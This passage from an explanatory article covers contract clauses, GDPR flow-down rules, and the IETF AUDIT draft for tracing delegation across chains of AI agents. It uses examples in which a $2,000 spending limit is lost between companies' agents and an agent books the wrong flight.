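| Incident notice | Birch must report overspending within 24 hours | When the notice arrived, but not when Birch discovered the problem |

Lawyers call the first of these a flow-down clause. Article 28 of the EU's GDPR already requires something similar. A company that processes personal data for another needs permission to bring in a subcontractor, must impose the same data protection duties on the subcontractor, and remains fully liable if the subcontractor fails to meet them. Maya's restriction on records would fit this pattern well, although the GDPR would apply only to personal data in the record, such as the name of a contact at the delivery address.

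Flow-down clauses can fail when agents choose subcontractors in the middle of a job, because Birch's agent could call a broker that has signed nothing. Birch could prevent this by restricting its agent to a list of brokers that have accepted the clause. The agent would have fewer brokers to choose from, but software could check the list.

The most useful clause would probably be one that Cedar's software can check before accepting a job and a court can apply afterwards. Birch and Cedar could agree that an order for a client binds Birch only if it comes with that client's valid grant and stays within the grant's limits. Article 7 of the UN's model law encourages companies to agree on such procedures. Cedar would have no excuse for skipping the check, since it couldn't collect payment without a grant. The clause would have to exempt Birch's own shipments, and the companies would still need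 ordinary contract language for restrictions that software can't evaluate.

### Nobody has the whole record

All of these rules depend on finding out what happened. Alder has Maya's instruction and its agent's message to Birch. Birch has that message and the one its agent sent to Cedar. Cedar has Birch's request and the $9,000 charge, but no record of what Maya wanted. Each company also has a reason to present its logs in a way that favors itself.

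Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace an agent's action to the person behind it, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They find that few documented systems reliably offer all three.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a traveler who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent calls a booking agency's agent, which calls an airline's, and the traveler gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the traveler can't tell which of the three agents was at fault, so doesn't know whom to ask for a refund.

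Their proposal is the architecture behind AUDIT, the effort to get the IETF to work on tracing delegation between agents. Each participant records its own actions, and every request carries shared identifiers that link the records together. For order 4471, the records might be:

1. Maya's approval software records her instruction and the $2,000 limit.
2. Alder's agent records that it passed the job and the limit to Birch.
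3. Birch's agent records that it passed the job to Cedar, with no limit.
4. Cedar's service records a $9,000 charge.

An auditor with all four records could see that the limit disappeared at Birch. A company's log of its own agent isn't enough to convince an outsider, so the draft recommends keeping the audit store separate from the agent. The draft also allows independent logs, which make it hard to deny later that a record existed. Companies can instead keep their own stores and exchange records directly, but the auditor then has to trust each company more.

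These records would make the companies' contracts easier to enforce. If Birch claimed to have sent the limit, an auditor could compare its record with Cedar's. The auditor would need permission to see both, so Alder would want audit rights that extend to Cedar. The design could help Alder prove afterward that it doesn't owe the $7,000, but it wouldn't stop Cedar from committing the money.

AUDIT is still at an early stage. In the May 2026 request for a session, Kühlewind proposed forming an IETF working group, the usual route to a standard. After the November meeting in San Francisco, Flanagan still describes AUDIT as a "Birds of a Feather" session, the IETF's term for a meeting to explore whether a topic should have its own working group. The September version of the architecture is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, and it expires on March 11, 2027 unless a newer version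 replaces it. For now, companies that want matching records will have to require them in their contracts.
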